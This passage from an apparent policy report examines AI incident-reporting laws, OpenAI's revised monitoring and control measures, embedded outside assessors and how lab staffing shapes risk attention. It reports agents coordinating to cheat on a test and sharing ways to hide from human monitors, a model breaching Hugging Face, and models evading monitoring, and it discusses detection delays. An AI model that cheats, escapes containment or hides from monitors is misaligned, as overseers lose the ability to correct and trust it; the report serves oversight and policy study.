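| Is it binding? | No | Yes | Yes |

The laws require companies to report more dangerous incidents sooner, while OpenAI's framework gives OpenAI more time to report them. This is partly because a regulator can act on a rough first account, whereas OpenAI's reports are meant to explain a case to researchers. Still, the public could learn about a minor case within two weeks and about a major one months later.

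A company can also satisfy a regulator without telling the public anything. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan that covers more kinds of incident than the reporting laws do. OpenAI may learn of an incident from automatic monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff judge its severity, investigate the cause and try to contain the damage, then determine whether a law requires a report. The framework refers to "required deadlines" without stating them, so readers have to look them up in the laws.

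### Misalignment that harms nobody yet

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly depends on harm. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model or tampering with its weights. The one kind of incident that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

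The exception might cover the wiki agents, because they shared advice on hiding their behaviour from human monitors, though OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test doesn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the US transparency laws wouldn't cover these events. He wants legislators to extend the laws because voluntary disclosure has limits.

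The Frontier Governance Framework has a similar gap. Its definition of loss of control seems to describe both incidents, but neither came close to its examples of severe harm, which begin at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

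Incidents without serious harm may be the most useful ones to report. Agents that coordinate to cheat on a test are doing some of what a dangerous group of agents would have to do, such as finding a way to communicate, sharing discoveries and avoiding monitoring. An incident report that arrives only after 50 deaths comes too late for anyone to learn from such early signs. Under a wider reporting duty, regulators could receive thousands of trivial reports, since models make things up and ignore instructions every day. Legislators could limit the duty to cases where a model acted on outside systems without permission or concealed its actions from the developer.

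OpenAI's voluntary framework covers many of these cases because they don't have to involve harm to qualify. But it lets the company judge its own cases and provides no outside appeal for employees who are overruled. It also applies only to OpenAI.

By November, California had sued OpenAI, and a court was set to examine some of these events. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That number is an allegation that OpenAI can contest, but if it is roughly right, the public had learned of only a small fraction of the incidents.

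### The unfinished rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, it did so because Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI said that the framework, most of which it dated to December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. In a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes, the company said it wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

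OpenAI's most concrete change was to its monitoring. New classifiers check every token a model produces, and OpenAI wants them to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. They add about 20% to the computing power a job requires. OpenAI made them mandatory for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August it had also applied them whenever Astra used tools.

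In late November, the latest known version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was still version 2, from April 2025, but OpenAI had published parts of what a new one might contain. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, proposes that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about the risks of going ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

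Version 2 mainly required OpenAI to justify releasing a model. A safety case for training would also require it to justify running one in its own test environment, which would fill the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. The effect would depend on who can reject a weak argument, because an internal document is easy to approve when rejecting it would delay an expensive training run.

### OpenAI's account in November

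OpenAI described its new controls on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers models from research through internal use to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models in environments without an internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, they automatically stop the work.

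According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), OpenAI had concluded from the Hugging Face breach that it could not rely on isolation alone to contain capable models. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a system called the Control Room, which can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a job's researchers haven't written their own way to stop it.

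Faster detection would help much more than a faster stop, because the 35-second stop can't begin until a person or system detects the problem. If an alert takes the full 30 minutes, an agent has nearly that long to act before anyone can order the stop. The agents in the Hugging Face case exchanged 70,000 messages in about a week, or roughly 200 every half hour.

Isolation is less practical once employees start using a model, because they may give it access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. OpenAI says it then relies more on the model's alignment, system-wide protections and real-time monitoring, especially for attempts to get around security limits or send out sensitive data. The company accepts that writing safety cases during training will slow its releases.

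### What other labs have agreed to

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps to slow AI development and allow more time to manage its risks. The first was to let outside evaluators work inside the labs. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic committed to this step on its own and that Altman promised to match it.

OpenAI named its first four outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. It will get access to flagged behaviour and records of past interventions, which should help it find incidents that OpenAI overlooked. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and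 Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The agreements include procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and the timing of publication. These address some of the complaints about the Hugging Face review, where the reviewers had only days on site. Krueger wanted dozens of people from organisations with no relationship with OpenAI to protect. The agreements don't resolve his concern, because OpenAI still chooses the assessors and can decline to invite them back.

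OpenAI linked the assessments to its obligations under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and, according to Associated Press, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor may find incidents that a company has missed or kept quiet, but whether the public hears about them depends on what the auditor is free to publish.

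## How teams and staffing affect which risks get attention, 2023 to 2026

A lab's own staff do most of the searching for dangers, while outside assessors study a few questions for a few months. How a lab organises its staff could therefore affect which dangers it finds. A risk with its own team, budget and influential manager should get more attention than one that several people work on alongside their main jobs. Some documented cases fit this idea, but most of them come from OpenAI, and many have other plausible explanations.

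### How an organisation can steer attention

A lab can make a person or team responsible for a risk. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Korbak helped investigate why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. If nobody had had that job, several people might have noticed the problem and assumed that somebody else was dealing with it.

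The specialists a lab hires also bring their own concerns, which probably differ by field. Before Mikita Balesni joined OpenAI, he was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he was among the first people to notice that models were becoming aware of being tested. At OpenAI he worked on tests for misalignment.

Researchers need computing power to study large models. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over the next four years. Fortune later reported that the team never got it. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that its research was getting harder to do.

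Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety research's share of its computing power would have shrunk as the company grew. For example, a lab that starts with 100 units of computing power, reserves 20 for safety research and doubles its total every year will have 800 units after three years, and the reserved 20 will be 2.5% of them. Under OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring rules, by contrast, the computing power for the required classifiers grows with the training work, and no team has to ask for it.

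Reporting lines determine who hears a concern and what else that person is responsible for. In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one manager, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), which relayed a report by Wired. The safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. A manager in Glaese's position may be able to stop a risky experiment without having to persuade another department, but is also responsible for the research it would produce and so has a reason to let it continue.

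Somebody needs the power to delay a release. In September 2024 OpenAI said its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Staff who can take a problem to such a committee have more influence than staff who can only write a report, provided the committee hears about the problem in time.

### OpenAI's changing safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work more publicly than its competitors have.

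| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI creates Superalignment |
| October 2023 | OpenAI announces Preparedness, under Aleksander Madry |
| May 2024 | Superalignment's two leaders resign, and OpenAI breaks up the team |
| Mid-2024 | Madry moves to a job on AI reasoning |
| September 2024 | OpenAI creates Mission Alignment |
| October 2024 | OpenAI disbands AGI Readiness |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment |
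| July 2026 | Safety and research come under one manager; the Financial Times later reports that Preparedness closed this month, which OpenAI denies |
| October 2026 | Madry, who left in May, returns |

Leike blamed OpenAI's priorities for his resignation, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported at the time in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Fortune (2024) later named eight more people who had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, estimated that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of very capable AI remained. He was a critic of the company and no longer worked there, but the named departures support his general account of safety staff leaving.

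OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI disbanded the team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. He wanted more freedom to publish, and he thought no leading lab was ready. Mission Alignment was a small team that explained the company's mission to employees and the public. When OpenAI disbanded that team, its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. By August 2026, Achiam had also left OpenAI, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

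These teams had different jobs, although critics often treat their closures as a single decline. Breaking up Superalignment affected research on future systems, while closing Mission Alignment probably had little effect on which tests OpenAI ran. Preparedness assessed OpenAI's newest models for the catastrophic risks in the company's safety framework, so what happened to that team matters most for which risks OpenAI looks for before a release.

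### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July (summarised in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for preparedness, with different people in charge of biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts", but Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

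OpenAI disputed the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, who acknowledged that she should have asked for comment before publishing. OpenAI said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. It gave ETV Bharat the same statement. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article.

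Nobody disputes that OpenAI has given individual risks to senior specialists, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team. The answer depends on details missing from both accounts, such as whether the specialists share a budget, whether they meet to compare risks, and whether anyone below Jain is responsible for the whole framework.

The three areas in OpenAI's statement are also the three tracked categories in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The spokesperson named no leader for the five research categories, which include long-range autonomy and sandbagging. This is weak evidence that no one is responsible for those categories, since a short press statement need not list everyone. OpenAI could easily clarify this.

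Madry, the founding head of Preparedness, returned to OpenAI in October. In posts that appear in La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), he wrote that AI had entered "a different regime" of progress since he left. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he had asked Madry to work with him on the pace and consequences of that progress. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that neither of them gave Madry's formal title. OpenAI has not announced that the specialists report to him or that it has restored his old team.

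### One central team or an owner for each risk

A central team can compare risks. If one specialist considers a 1% chance of disaster acceptable and another is alarmed by 0.1%, the team can ask why. It can also apply one standard of evidence to biology and cybersecurity, and move people to a neglected area when it becomes urgent. The team may be more independent too, because its manager doesn't have to meet a deadline for the model the team is testing. And if its leader objects to a release, the chief executive has to overrule an identifiable person.

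There is also a good case for spreading risk owners across teams. A cyber specialist who works with the people training a model will learn about a new ability before a central team receives the finished version, and can suggest a change while it is still easy to make. Early involvement matters more when the danger arises during training or testing, as it did in the Hugging Face breach, because a review just before release comes too late. Other staff can also easily start leaving safety to a separate safety team.

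The arrangement is weakest for risks that cross categories. An autonomous model with strong cyber skills could attack an outside system during a task unrelated to hacking. Suppose a lab runs 200,000 agents a year. Its alignment staff find that one run in 2,000 goes outside its instructions, but they aren't alarmed because every case so far has been trivial. Its cyber staff find that the model can break into 10% of the systems it attacks, but no outsider can use the model, so they aren't alarmed either.

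Each group may have judged its own subject sensibly. But in this invented example, their combined figures imply 100 stray runs a year, and about ten successful attacks if every stray run attacked an outside system. Most stray runs would attack nothing, so the estimate should be lower, but a lab that never makes the calculation won't know how much lower. The lab needs somebody who knows both figures and is responsible for combining them.

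The number of combinations grows quickly. With *n* risk areas there are

*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

pairs. OpenAI's three tracked categories make three pairs, which three people can discuss over lunch. Its three tracked and five research categories together make 28. Many of those pairs will be unimportant, but somebody has to work out which ones matter.

A written rule, such as OpenAI's extra reporting duty for dangerous models that can also act alone, can catch some risks that cross categories without a central team. But it covers only combinations that somebody foresaw. For the others, a lab could keep its specialists inside the research teams and make one person responsible for risks that cross categories. That person would need some computing power and the right to bring a case directly to the group that reviews releases. This seems better than relying only on a central team or only on specialists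 inside research teams, though it would fail if the person were given the job without that computing power and right.

### Who decides, and how many people do the work

Specialists rarely make the final decision about a release.

| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | Board, partly through its Safety and Security Committee |
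| Anthropic | Staff who prepare the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval some decisions require |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council, among others | The appropriate internal governance body | Depends on the body |

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the chief executive can accept or reject, and the board can reverse his decision. Outsiders can see that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but not whether the advisory group, the chief executive or the board committee insisted on it. They therefore cannot tell whether the power to delay a release works when the chief executive wants to go ahead.

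In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. He understood the models well and had enough standing to be heard, but like Glaese, he had both research and safety duties. Google DeepMind described two main councils in 2025. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses extreme risks and recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations.

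Published staff numbers are scarce and hard to compare. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team said in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The team had therefore nearly doubled since the start of 2023, but these percentages don't show how many people it had. Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI is a headcount, but it covers only one kind of work at one moment.

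In the largest known transfer of staff, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy after its incidents in 2026. This was a substantial commitment, because those engineers would otherwise have been building things to sell. A product engineer can probably start useful security work within weeks, but can't become a virologist or an expert on deceptive models in that time. This suggests that a lab that responds to an emergency by moving existing staff will tend to strengthen the areas closest to ordinary software engineering, though Anthropic may also have hired other specialists.

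The engineers moved after Anthropic's incidents, so in this case attention to a risk determined the staffing. This makes it harder to show that staffing determines attention.

### What departing staff have said

David Robinson is one of several people who have left labs with public warnings. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches of leading models. In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, he argued that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next kept it from taking enough care. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Robinson's account deserves weight because he saw the process repeatedly, but his complaint is about speed and culture, and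 it could apply however a company organised its safety teams.

Other departing staff were vaguer about their concerns. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on the company's values. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. He had worked on pretraining, so his departure did not shrink a safety team.

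Safety staff may have left OpenAI at a higher rate than everyone else, but a list of departures can't show this without the number of people in each group. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists ten senior people besides Robinson who left in 2026. Three of them, Heidecke, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had jobs related to safety or the effects of AI. The others included the chief revenue, operating and marketing officers.

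OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang is the most disputed case. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its review of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had helped lead its work on safety cases. When the firings became public on 1 October, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

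A week later, the three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking a story about Astra's monitorability to The Information and said they had followed the norms of the time. Wang had opened a sensitive e-mail using access an executive had given her for recruiting. By her account, she had already asked IT to remove the access, and she reported the mistake within minutes. The three also warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak.

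Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models. OpenAI rejected this in a statement reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). It referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described and said it never fires people for raising concerns. It gave no details, citing the privacy of employment matters.

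Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot fairly publish, and the researchers may be right about its motives. But the effect on other staff only partly depends on who is right. If employees can't tell which conversations with outside experts are allowed, the cautious ones will have fewer of them. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clear rules, which would help even if all three dismissals were justified.

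The researchers feared that OpenAI might use the firings to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. Later events only partly confirmed this. In September, Altman promised "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI named METR as one of four embedded assessors. But Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI said it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

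Testimony about labs is likely to overrepresent some critics and leave out others. People who leave angry are more likely to write essays than people who leave for a better salary. But for years OpenAI required departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned, which may have kept some critics quiet. The practice became public in May 2024 after Kokotajlo refused to sign. Current employees still have reasons to be careful about what they say.

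### Does structure change which risks get attention?

Leike's account is the most direct evidence that a team's resources affect which risks get attention. He said a lack of computing power made his team's research harder, which is how one would expect the effect to work. But the account covers only one team, as described by its own leader, and it doesn't show how much more research the team would have done with the computing power it was promised.

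A better test would compare what labs did before and after a reorganisation. Suppose a lab splits up its central safety team, and its yearly number of misalignment tests falls from 12 to 9. That looks like an effect of the split. But if another lab kept its team and increased its tests from 12 to 15 over the same period, the first lab is six tests below where it might have been:

(9 − 12) − (15 − 12) = −6.

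The comparison assumes that the two labs would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It would mislead if only one of them faced a new law or had just suffered an incident. The number of tests is also a crude measure, because one eight-week laboratory trial can be more informative than 20 sets of questions. Researchers could allow for these problems if labs published staff numbers and tests by risk area every year. Labs have published neither consistently enough to make the comparison possible, and no publicly known study has isolated the effect of team structure on the risks an AI lab examines.

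That leaves the order of events. The causes in the last column below are inferences, and more than one cause may have contributed.

| Change in attention | Known change of organisation beforehand | Another likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | Madry had left Preparedness, but the team remained | Persuasion was hard to measure and fitted the severity rule poorly |
| OpenAI names manipulation as a risk, May 2026 | None | European rules |
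| Anthropic opens a channel for cyber jailbreaks, June 2026 | None | The US government's action over Fable 5 |
| OpenAI extends monitoring during training, August 2026 | Safety and research had merged in July | The Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, September 2026 | OpenAI had reorganised preparedness work in July | Astra's test results |

Law and government pressure explain the second and third rows better than staffing does. Ease of measurement probably explains much of the first row and may also affect hiring. A lab can easily find work for a specialist who has a good test to run, and that specialist will then develop more tests, so labs gradually build teams for measurable risks but not for unmeasurable ones. In that case, the team does cause later attention to the risk, but ease of measurement was the original cause.

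Commercial demand can produce the same pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer models to security teams, so they have a business reason to employ cyber specialists and learn what their models can do. This demand can increase both cyber staffing and cyber testing, so finding a lot of both at one lab doesn't show that the staff caused the tests. Competition also affects what a lab neglects. According to Engadget, Altman had asked employees to spend less time on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT before the streamlining that OpenAI reportedly described.

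Closing the Preparedness team can't have caused the Hugging Face breach, though that is a popular explanation. The attack was over by mid-July, and even the Financial Times put the team's end at the end of the month. If anything, the breach is evidence that a central team is not enough, though Heidecke's departure and the merger with research, which became public on 10 July, may have distracted people at the time.

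OpenAI's treatment of Astra provides some evidence on the effects of spreading ownership of risks. After reorganising its preparedness work, the company recognised a Critical cyber risk in the model and delayed parts of the release, so the new arrangement could handle a danger with a named owner and good tests. Yet OpenAI assigned the same model no tier for loss of control, even though it could evade some monitoring. This roughly fits the idea that risks without a single owner get less attention. But it could also be because loss of control is harder to measure, and OpenAI had already called its tiers for that risk exploratory before the reorganisation.

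Embedded assessors could help separate these explanations by asking staff who is responsible for each risk and which tests they had to abandon. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. But if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. They also can't publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a finding, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report.
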